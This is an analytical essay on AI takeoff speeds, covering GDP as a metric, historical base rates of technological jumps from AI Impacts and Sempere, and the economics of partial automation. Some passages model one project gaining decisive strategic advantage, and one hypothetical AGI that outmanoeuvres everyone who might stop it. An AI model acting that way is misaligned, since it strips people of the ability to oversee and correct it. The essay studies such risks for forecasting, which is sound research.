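Yudkowsky expects economic output to stay on trend until the world ends. He argued that some processes, including world GDP, stay smooth even when discontinuous things happen inside them. Regulation and reluctance to change hold back whatever would push GDP off trend, until an AI is powerful enough to ignore them. In his view, smooth GDP is therefore no evidence of smooth progress in AI. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* builds on this kind of view by suggesting a separate term for a world with very strong AI tools that haven't made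 everybody rich.

GDP has another problem, which would remain even if people adopted AI instantly. Real GDP adds up goods at fixed prices, so the result depends on which year's prices one uses. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* illustrates this with an economy that makes only apples and brass. At first people buy 3 units of each, at $1 a unit. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to $0.10, and people buy 15 units of it.

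- At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, or threefold.
- At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or by 36%.

Statisticians usually use recent prices, so the goods that improved most get the least weight. Wentworth concluded that GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology hasn't revolutionized, and that it would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI. The official American figures use chaining, which recalculates the weights as prices change. A typical formula takes the geometric mean of the two results, which here gives growth of about 100%. Chaining reduces the problem over short periods, but Wentworth thought his conclusion still largely held over long ones.

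The economist Philip Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI, goes further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). He starts from the way statisticians calculate growth, which is to weight each good's growth by its share of spending. Suppose a hypothetical economy produces only food, and its output grows at 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows at 1% a year. Once people spend 60% of their money on music, measured growth is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. It has nearly halved, even though people have music as well as all the food they would have had without it.

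Trammell agrees that richer countries are generally better places to live, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over time. But he argues that we can't tell from either fact whether a future with faster GDP growth would be more advanced than one with slower growth. With robots that can build more robots, prosperity could explode while GDP did not, or the reverse.

This complicates the doubling test because the test compares possible futures. A world where AI mainly makes more of what already exists could pass the test, even if a more advanced world where AI mainly invents new things would fail it.

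### What speaks for keeping it

Kokotajlo reported that he had discussed his essay with Christiano, who wasn't convinced. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then put an AI to use in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. If so, the delays Kokotajlo's argument relied on would shrink as AI improved.

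Kokotajlo's main historical example is also weaker than it appears. He had argued that Europeans conquered much of the world by 1700, before world output began to accelerate. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* pointed out that growth in the leading countries was already extraordinary. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate would have multiplied a population some 4,000 times if it had lasted from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, while the usual estimates of actual growth over that period are nearer fiftyfold. Kokotajlo answered that a contemporary might have dismissed the early growth as noise or recovery from disasters, but accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world GDP,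 and thought the share prices of AI companies were a better guide too.

Another advantage of GDP is that a large change in it is hard to cherry-pick. Almost any AI system has *some* precursor on *some* measure, so a person who can choose the measure afterwards can always find continuity. But if world output doubles over four years, weaker AI has clearly mattered, whatever the flaws in the price index, and that would be good evidence for Christiano's conclusion. Low growth would be poor evidence against it, because it could mean that AI is weak, that people are slow to adopt it, that regulators have blocked it, or that its benefits are in goods that have become nearly free.

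Kokotajlo proposed replacing the test with five questions about the period before the point of no return. Do smaller failures give people a chance to learn? Are the AI systems diverse, rather than all copies of one model? Are many people alarmed? Is progress spread across many projects? Is the world already changing in strange ways? The more often the answer is yes, the slower the takeoff in his sense.

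He also described two futures that his definition and the GDP test would classify differently. In one, everybody can see AI advancing for years and profitable applications are common, but adoption is so slow that economic growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. In the other, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might have stopped it, but it is so expensive that the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Under Christiano's GDP test, the first takeoff is fast and the second is slow, whereas someone worried about warning would want the opposite classification.

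### Breaks, speed and time remaining

Much of the confusion about takeoff comes from merging three questions. Is there a break in the trend? How steep is the trend? And how long is it until AGI? Here are three invented histories of an index of AI ability that stands at 1 today and reaches AGI at 1,024, which is ten doublings away:

| History | Break in trend? | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles every year | No | 10 years |
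| Ability doubles every two months | No | 20 months |
| Ability doubles every two years for ten years, then a new idea multiplies it by 32 overnight | Yes, equal to 10 years of progress | 10 years |

The first and third histories take equally long, but only the first lets researchers study an AI half as capable as AGI before AGI exists. The second has no break, but it leaves much less time to prepare than the third. Someone told only that progress will be "continuous" doesn't know whether to expect the first or the second.

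The distinction also affects how to read AI Impacts' research, which measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. A 32-fold leap counts as ten years on a trend that doubles every two years, but only ten months on one that doubles every two months. Grace counted only jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities, so a finding of "no discontinuity" in a fast-moving field is compatible with very large leaps. For example, if the computing power in the largest AI training runs is growing tenfold a year, a secret project that used 10,000 times as much as its rivals would be only four years ahead, and wouldn't count as a discontinuity.

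The time it takes to cross a technical gap also depends on the speed of progress. The best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* was that training an AGI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Developers would cross that gap in four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or in two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

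### How a lead in months grows into an advantage

Speed matters for who ends up in control, too. Suppose one project is always six months ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every *T* months, the leader's systems are 2^(6/*T*) times as capable as the rival's:

| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
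| 1 month | 64 times |

Nothing in the table requires a break in trend. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this idea against people who thought that a continuous takeoff ruled out one project dominating the world. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he argued, a country thirty years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads of that size. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be in a position to take over, even in Christiano's kind of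 future.

Some of the details are doubtful. Germany in 1939 depended on imports that the world of 1910 couldn't have supplied. And in his example scenario, Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50. Six months would equal thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

He later found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world produces 100 useful ideas a year, a project with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 100 ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

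Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The table shows the same pattern, which holds if each project relies entirely on its own ideas. But if nine tenths of the leader's progress comes from published research that its rivals can also use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

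Kokotajlo said in the discussion below the review that this led to something close to the opposite of his original conclusion, at least where many projects share in the progress. The part of his argument that survives is that a lead of months could be decisive if a project could keep it, which would be easier if progress were concentrated. He guessed that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. A commenter added that leaks and espionage might not speed up as much as research does, which would make it easier to keep secrets for long enough. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of others and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

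Continuous technical progress therefore doesn't guarantee a balance of power. The relevant measure is the gap between the leader and everyone else, which depends at least as much on secrecy and on who pays for research as on how smoothly the technology improves.

### Whose reaction counts

The writer Gwern Branwen has objected that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless for thinking about AI risk. He argued that with enough hindsight and enough variables, a determined researcher can make anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic, whose case counts rose smoothly. If a few specialists watch a number climb for weeks or years without knowing what it will lead to, that doesn't help anyone else. He suggested asking instead whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups and their decision-making, such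 as whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

This is a strong objection to drawing comfort from loss curves. But it also suggests a better measure, which is how much AI's relevant ability grows in the time a group takes to react. We can estimate that time. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law. If the ability doubles every year, it will be 8 times greater when the law takes effect than when work on it began. If it doubles every three months, it will be 4,096 times greater. Both curves are smooth, but for the legislature the second is effectively a jump. An AI laboratory that can change its plans in a week could manage even the faster curve, because the ability would grow by only about 5% between decisions.

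The right measure of progress depends on the decision being made. It is the quantity whose change would make that decision wrong, and what matters is how much it changes in the time it takes to decide again.

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether safety methods that worked on one AI will work on the next | The difference in dangerous abilities between successive systems, with scoring that shows partial success |
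| Whether to wait for clearer signs before regulating | Growth in what AI can do, over the years a law takes |
| Whether to prepare for mass unemployment | The share of paid tasks AI can complete for less than a worker costs |
| Whether to fear that one project will dominate | The leader's advantage over its rivals, and how much of its progress they share |
| How much tax revenue to expect | GDP |

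Christiano's own argument requires usefulness at a given cost to rise continuously, and slowly enough for people to act on what they learn from weaker systems.

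## Estimating how often technologies jump

Christiano thought history supported his view, since in most technologies earlier systems have done nearly the same things as later ones. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for exceptions in order to find a base rate, a first estimate of how likely a jump is before considering anything special about AI.

### How to measure a jump in years

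AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project last revised substantially in 2020, describes a procedure with four main steps:

1. Choose a metric, such as the weight of cotton one person can gin in a day, and collect its past records.
2. Work out the rate of past progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve.
3. Divide the gain since the last record by that rate, which gives the number of years of progress it represents, and subtract the years that actually passed.
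4. Judge whether the old trend was clear enough to rule out the new record. If it was, the discontinuity is robust.

Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 200 / 2 = 100 years. It took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts counted discontinuities of more than ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large, so this one would be counted but not classed as large.

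The result depends heavily on the second step. If the metric had sped up to 20 units a year in recent decades, the same 200 units would represent only ten years of progress, and the machine would be five years early and wouldn't count. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says that researchers chose the shape and starting date of each trend by judgement. When progress sped up, they waited for two fast records in a row before switching to the faster rate, so the second record of a new era could also register as a jump. This is one reason for the robustness test. The second of the great Egyptian pyramids, at Meidum, was more than a thousand years early by this method, but Grace didn't count it as robust because it was unclear what trend to expect after the first pyramid.

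Subtracting the elapsed years means that a metric that stalls for a century and then catches up with its old trend overnight has a discontinuity of zero, even though the catch-up would seem sudden to people at the time.

### What AI Impacts found

By 2020 the project had examined 38 trends:

| Size of jump | Jumps | Robust jumps | Trends with a robust jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 | 16 |
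| At least 100 years | 39 | 14 | 12 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. Ten events produced all the large robust jumps. The oldest was the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres high. Before it, the record for tall structures had taken seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen. The most recent, in 1987, was a ceramic that raised the record temperature for superconductivity from around 30 kelvin to over 90. The others were the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile.

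Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, and 14% of its total progress came from these jumps.

Even the yearly rate depends on how it is averaged. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged those rates. Pooling the years from all the trends instead gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any data. For example, if one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 4,900, the average of their rates is 0.5%, while the pooled rate is one in 5,000, or 0.02%.

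These trends are a biased sample of technology. AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It collected about ninety suggestions and favoured those that looked discontinuous and had usable data. It therefore described its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true rate could still be higher, because some trends covered short periods and poor data can hide a jump.

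In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and called the base rate "extremely low". By 2020, after more searching, Grace thought jumps, especially large ones, were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good cases as evidence that there were few, but AI Impacts later received better suggestions and found many jumps in places where it wasn't especially looking for them. The more systematic method also picked up departures from trend that nobody would notice on a graph, and she was less sure how much those mattered.

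Smaller steps are much more common. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 204 capabilities of electronic components, using 1.74 million entries from distributors' catalogues. They counted an advance whenever the top end of the products on sale improved by more than about 26% from one year of data to the next. They found 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. Among 29 hand-picked capabilities, 78% of the bursts of progress were over within a year.

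Whether AI Impacts would count a 26% gain as a large jump depends on the earlier rate of progress. If the component normally improves by 2% a year, the gain is worth about 12 years of progress, but at 10% a year it is worth less than two and a half. A technology can therefore advance mostly in steps and still never make a large jump. The steps were also hard to predict. When M'Hamdi and Jeong added twenty indicators of competition and market change to a forecast based on past advances, the forecast became less accurate in 15 of 19 test years.

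### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, rated 50 technologies by whether they plausibly had a discontinuity and how big it was. He took them from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had jumps he called big, including aviation, printing, aluminium and radar. He thought ceramics, condoms and roller coasters had probably developed without a jump.

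He guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust ones, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. But he thought the test was too strict because it excluded the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press.

This sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but the ratings are much rougher. Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. Critics disputed several cases. For example, he had listed a type of transistor invented in 1959 as a big jump, but a commenter pointed to data showing that the growth of computing per dollar hardly changed around then. Another thought the rise of petroleum showed only that people switch quickly to a better product, and asked whether their ability to heat their homes or travel had jumped.

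Somebody from AI Impacts explained in the comments why 32% and 24% measure different things. AI Impacts had taken technologies that people suggested, dropped the unpromising ones after a quick look, and collected data on the strong candidates that remained. Its 32% is the share of these strong candidates that had a large robust jump. Sempere's rating was closer to the quick look, so his 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that become strong candidates. Multiplying the two figures gives about 8%, which is nearly the same calculation Sempere had made with his guess of a third.

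The commenter then looked at the eight of Sempere's technologies that AI Impacts had also investigated. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and three of those seven (about 43%) had large robust jumps, so 32% might be too low. But a category as broad as "robotics" contains many technologies, and a jump in one of them is weak evidence about any other. The commenter thought AI might well be a similarly broad category, but noted that many jumps within it wouldn't matter for safety, since a jump in diagnosing cancer is less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

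Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to distinguish 32% from 43%. He also split his sample into broad and narrow technologies and found big jumps in 24% of each.

He raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump in AI from about 10% to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He admitted that he hadn't adjusted it "in a principled way". Commenters objected that GPT-3 had followed the existing trend in loss, so this reason seems weak.

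### The chance of a jump within ten years

These figures give very different answers to what sounds like one question: how likely is a large jump in AI within ten years?

At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a jump within ten years is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. Sempere's method gives a similar number for an ordinary technology. He measured the time from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, to its first big jump. The average was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at some point. Since only about 8% of technologies have a large robust jump, the chance over ten years is 8% × (1 − 0.99^10), or 0.8%. For AI, he assumed a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, which gives 30% × (1 − 0.98^10), or 5.5%, over ten years.

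The agreement between the two ordinary rates is partly luck. AI Impacts averaged over long histories of trends it had selected for being jumpy, while Sempere averaged over short histories of technologies he had not selected that way. Counting from the first mention of each technology instead of from 1750 raises Sempere's average wait to 1,055 years, because people had written about flying and used aluminium compounds since antiquity.

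The 14% figure answers a different question. If AGI is a particular level on some trend, we can ask whether progress will reach that level in small steps or pass it in a jump. Jumps are rare, but each one covers a lot of ground. Imagine a metric that rises by one unit a year for 900 years and also makes a single jump of 150 units:

- The chance that a given *year* contains the jump is 1 in 900, or 0.11%.
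- The chance that a given *level* falls within the jump is 150 in 1,050, or 14%.

These are almost exactly AI Impacts' two figures. If there is a 50% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, the chance of reaching it in that time by a large jump is about 50% × 14%, or 7%. The 7% may be too low even if the 14% is right, because a jump is one way for AGI to arrive early.

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
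| Will an ordinary trend make a large robust jump within ten years? | About 1% |
| Will AI make one, with Sempere's adjustment? | 5.5% |
| Will AGI arrive within ten years and by such a jump, if it has a 50% chance of arriving? | 7% |
| Will AGI arrive by such a jump, whenever it arrives? | 14% |
| Will at least one of twenty independent trends make such a jump within ten years? | 18% |

The yearly rate is useful for following a single trend. The last row is more useful to someone worried about many separate abilities, any of which could be dangerous, although real AI trends are far from independent. Christiano's claim that slightly weaker AI will come first is mainly about one level of ability, so the 14% is the most relevant of these estimates.

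The estimate of how often technologies jump is still rough. It is probably too high for technology in general because of the trends AI Impacts chose. On the other hand, measuring a jump in years of prior progress makes even a disruptive one look small in a field already moving as fast as AI.

### Whether the base rate applies to AI

One of Christiano's allies in the 2021 debates accepted Sempere's 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought it much too high for a jump near human-level AI. AI is already more than sixty years old, and a jump could come at many other points. This is a good objection to using the 24% for AGI, but it doesn't further reduce the 14%, which already refers to a particular level.

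The amount of effort going into AI is also a reason to expect fewer jumps than in most technologies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites AI Impacts' research to support its assumption that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps. It argues that when thousands of researchers work on something valuable, they divide it into many smaller problems. If the solutions depend on one another, overall progress is still limited by the remaining problems after a breakthrough on one. If the solutions are alternatives, total progress is the sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first.

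However, DeepMind's assumption concerns progress for a given amount of computing power, data and research effort. Capabilities could still shoot up over time if AI automates research, increasing the effort. AI Impacts measured progress over time, so its record doesn't directly test that assumption. The record includes jumps that came from sudden spending, which wouldn't violate the assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also acknowledges that the historical record may not apply if a new paradigm replaces present methods.

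Some of Yudkowsky's side think the historical record of technologies barely matters. In a follow-up discussion to the 2021 debate, one participant compared consulting it to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. In this view, we already know that general intelligence let humans take over the world, so the history of steam engines and telescopes adds almost nothing. A participant on the other side answered that he would start at about 5% and move a long way if he learned something comparable to the discovery of nuclear energy, but he saw nothing like that in AI. They disagree about how unusual general intelligence is. A count of past technologies can't settle that, but it gives a starting estimate to anyone who isn't yet convinced that AGI is in a class of its own.

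### Technologies that start from zero

AI Impacts left jumps from zero out of its base rate because every metric that starts at zero has one, and most are uninteresting. For example, when a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one. There was no previous progress, so the jump counts as infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate.

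The exclusion matters if AGI would be a new kind of thing. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one. It also raised the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount, and the base rate can't be used to predict how large that amount should be. The "starting high" argument is that AGI might also begin at a high level, on a measure that matters much more. Fully developed AGI would be far beyond present technology, so perhaps even the crudest version would be too.

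AI Impacts answered that an important new ability would make some broader metric jump too. For example, an AGI with a wholly new trait that transformed the economy would cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, an ability people have been improving for centuries. The broader metric doesn't start at zero, so the ordinary base rate applies to it.

The transatlantic telegraph illustrates what AI Impacts had in mind. The number of messages sent by cable started at zero, but people had been sending messages by ship for centuries. When ships and cable are measured together, the record for message speed jumped by more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Penicillin was also a new kind of treatment, but AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because earlier drugs had already brought great progress against the disease.

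This reply deals with the exclusion but not with how often a new kind of technology causes a jump in an old metric, which Grace listed among the questions she hadn't answered. Several of the ten large jumps came from new kinds of technology, including the first cable, the aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic, the missile and the nuclear bomb. If AGI is comparably new, the rate for all improvements, most of which are small refinements of existing machines, may understate its chance of causing a jump.

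In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa (2022) gives some evidence that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin couldn't make enough to save its first patient. Inventors trying to make something work at all usually sacrifice everything else. The clearest exception Korzekwa knew of was the nuclear bomb. He hadn't tested his patterns statistically, and thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong.

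### Faster growth after a jump

A jump often marks the beginning of a period of faster progress. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. Some of the changes were very large:

| Metric | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
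| Highest superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Record airspeed, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Books produced, after the printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |

If AI followed this pattern, a jump would give people less warning beforehand and less time to adapt afterwards. The ceramic superconductor that made the surprising jump in 1987 was the second of a new family. The first, a year earlier, was remarkable mainly because theory had seemed to forbid it, and it superconducted at a temperature close to the old record. Anyone who had understood its importance could have expected, before the large jump, that progress would speed up.

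Growth can also speed up without a jump. Korzekwa notes that telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years after. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in that metric. Progress is often fast before a famous invention, which makes the invention a smaller jump. The laser of 1960 followed explosive light sources from the 1940s that were already far brighter than anything before them. These cases support Christiano's view that there will be useful precursors.

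Faster growth doesn't always last, either. Egyptian builders went from the Pyramid of Djoser to the 146.5-metre Great Pyramid in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

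## Testing whether partly capable AI is worth deploying

Weaker AI could come years before AGI and still not matter much. Christiano's conclusion holds only if people find weaker AI worth using on a scale that changes the world. Korzekwa observed that the first version of an invention usually has little practical value, which gives some reason for doubt. If AI were nearly useless until it could replace a person completely, people would get little warning and little practice in the years before AGI.

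AI can be useful without being able to do a whole job. It can take over one task, as route-finding software did for drivers long before any computer could drive. It can help a person with a task, such as by suggesting code that a programmer accepts or rejects. It can also work alone where mistakes do little harm. Yudkowsky once asked where to find an ape that could drive a car with only ten times a human's accident rate. Nobody would want such a driver, but a shopper can still use a translation program that makes ten times as many mistakes as a professional to find out what a foreign website sells.

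How accurate an AI has to be to be worth using depends largely on how much it costs to check its work. Suppose a person does a task for $20. An AI attempts it for $1, and the person checks the result for $3 and redoes the task if the AI got it wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the average cost is 1 + 3 + 20(1 − *p*) dollars. This is less than $20 whenever *p* is above 20%, so even an AI that fails three times in four is worth using. If checking costs $15, the AI has to be right more than 80% of the time. If checking costs as much as doing the task, no accuracy is high enough. If people don't check and each mistake costs them $200, the AI has to be right about 90% of the time.

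The same AI can therefore be valuable for one task and worthless for another. If the accuracy required varies enough between tasks, steady gains in accuracy make AI useful for a few more of them each year, and its total value rises gradually.

### A job with ten tasks

In a hypothetical job, a worker earning $30 an hour does ten tasks that take an hour each. An AI can do nine of them equally well for $1 each.

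| Arrangement | Cost of the job | Share of the saving from full automation |
|---|---|---|
| The worker does everything | $300 | 0% |
| The AI does nine tasks and the worker does the tenth | $39 | 90% |
| The same, but the worker spends 20 minutes checking each of the AI's tasks | $129 | 59% |
| Nobody can separate the tasks, so the worker still does everything | $300 | 0% |
| A better AI does all ten tasks | $10 | 100% |

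The better AI saves only another $29 if the worker can do the tenth task separately, but the full $290 if the tasks are inseparable. Real jobs include both kinds. An accountant can approve books that an AI has prepared, but someone who has to sit in a car ready to take the wheel saves almost no time, even if the car drives itself nine tenths of the way.

Costs understate the importance of the last task, though. If an AI does *k* of the ten tasks, a worker who does only the rest can complete 10/(10 − *k*) times as many jobs, which is twice as many when the AI does five tasks, five times as many when it does eight, and ten times as many when it does nine. Once the AI does all ten, output depends on the number of computers instead of the number of workers. So even when tasks separate neatly, AGI could have a much larger effect on growth than AI that does nine tenths of all tasks. But even a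 tenfold increase in output would take the world economy more than eighty years at its present rate of growth.

Software development is closer to the middle of this range. The blogger Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work. If AI doubles the speed of that part, the whole process takes 12.5–17.5% less time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, a team could produce only about a third to a half more, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. The gain grows as AI takes over those tasks too, and grows fastest when few are left.

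### Uneven skills

In the ten-task example, every task is equally hard for the AI. In practice, AI is much better at some tasks than at others, and AI Impacts considered whether this unevenness could cause a jump. A self-driving car can replace a driver only when even its weakest driving skill is good enough. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly as such cars become common.

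Here is an invented version, in which a human driver scores 100 on every skill:

| The car's skill | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling roadworks | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Noticing bicycles | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| Reacting quickly | 100 | 300 | 500 |

The car can't replace a driver until year 10, when it is already two and a half times as good as a person at noticing bicycles. If AGI arrived the same way, the first system able to replace people would be far better than them in most respects.

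AI Impacts' general reply, that technology can usually help people first, works well for bicycles. If the car can warn its driver about them, the warnings start to be useful in about year 3, and cyclists gradually become safer. AI Impacts also argued that one kind of system replaces another fairly often, so large jumps would be more common if replacement regularly caused them. It would reconsider if it had overlooked such jumps, perhaps because they looked like a new product starting from zero or happened on measures that are hard to track.

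The 2018 argument includes the concession that some AI skills are hard for people to use. For example, a driver can't make use of a computer's quick reactions if the computer can't drive safely. Automatic emergency braking is a partial exception, but only because the right action in an emergency is often just to brake.

In office work too, speed may be the hardest thing for people to supply when they do the tasks an AI can't. Suppose an AI finishes nine tasks in a minute and then waits an hour for a person to do the tenth. The job takes 61 minutes. An AI that could also do the tenth task at its usual speed would finish in a little over one minute, about 55 times as fast. Christiano discussed this kind of jump in *Takeoff speeds* but didn't expect it, because he thought that by the time people left a process completely, they would be improving its output only modestly. This is plausible if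 a slightly worse AI can do the tenth task badly but quickly, since an employer in a hurry would accept the lower quality and remove the person early. It is less plausible if a bad result on the tenth task ruins the other nine. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's description didn't fit how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go.

### Overtaking people

Another argument for a jump is that people do most of the world's valuable work, so an AI that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could suddenly become far more valuable. This argument doesn't require anything special about human intelligence. It would also explain why AGI might cause a jump when most technologies don't, because technologies rarely overtake something as widespread and important as human workers.

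AI Impacts replied that people vary in skill and that AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times. A sharp threshold can still appear if an employer has to choose either the person or the AI for the whole job. AI Impacts said it would take the argument for such a threshold more seriously if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important respect.

How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability matters more than how wide that range is. Imagine 1,000 translators whose abilities are evenly spaced. If AI takes ten years to go from the level of the worst to the level of the best, it overtakes 100 of them a year, and young people have time to choose another profession. If it takes six months, it overtakes nearly 170 a month. Progress is continuous in both cases, but for the translators the second is practically the same as a sudden jump.

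Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks, but a comparison he made in the comments on *Takeoff speeds* suggests that this might not take decades. Asked about the difference between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size, Christiano compared it to making a car 50% faster. The land speed record had taken about eight years to rise by that much. If computing improves ten times as fast as heavy industry, AI would go from average to von Neumann in less than ten months. Christiano didn't think the analogy was very good, and the number isn't reliable. But if it is even roughly right for the abilities that matter most, differences between people won't do much to spread out the arrival of AGI.

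### Half a word processor

The most pessimistic view of weaker AI is that it resembles half a word processor. AI Impacts mentioned this comparison while discussing whether AGI might be unusually hard to build in a working but inferior form, but said it didn't understand the reasons for this view well enough to explain them. Its closest answer was that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, then humans are working examples of a lesser general intelligence.

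That answer helps only above the human level. Humans have transformed the world, but that doesn't show whether a system well below their level would be worth having.

The comparison is also ambiguous. A word processor with half its code missing won't run, but one with only half its features, which can edit text without formatting it, is a text editor, and many people use those. Developers who want to sell something before it is complete will choose which features to finish first, and Christiano's argument relies on this kind of choice. The pessimistic view requires general intelligence to be more like the code, with parts that do nothing until the last one is in place.

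Yudkowsky's example of a threshold in usefulness was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version did not replace other methods of finding those shapes, but AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start doing so. Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that it wasn't worth much. He would be surprised if research projects regularly produced far more value than they cost, but not if somebody picked out one that had returned ten times its cost. He probably guessed too low, at least about the program's scientific value, since two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Still, one program can succeed where its predecessor failed even if AI as a whole progresses gradually.

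Whether anyone can meet Yudkowsky's challenge to name a precursor of Amazon or Bitcoin with a tenth of its success may also depend on whether the precursor must use the same technology or only meet the same need. He mentioned one candidate himself, an earlier digital currency called e-gold. In his view, nobody could have succeeded with a currency 10% better than e-gold, because e-gold was already illegal, so an inventor had to go all the way to Bitcoin, which governments found harder to stop. People had wanted and used private digital money before Bitcoin, but Bitcoin's design had no successful predecessor. Amazon also met an existing need, taking over business that bookshops and mail-order companies had been doing for generations.

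### What customers pay

AI companies' sales now provide a direct test. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic took in about $17 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

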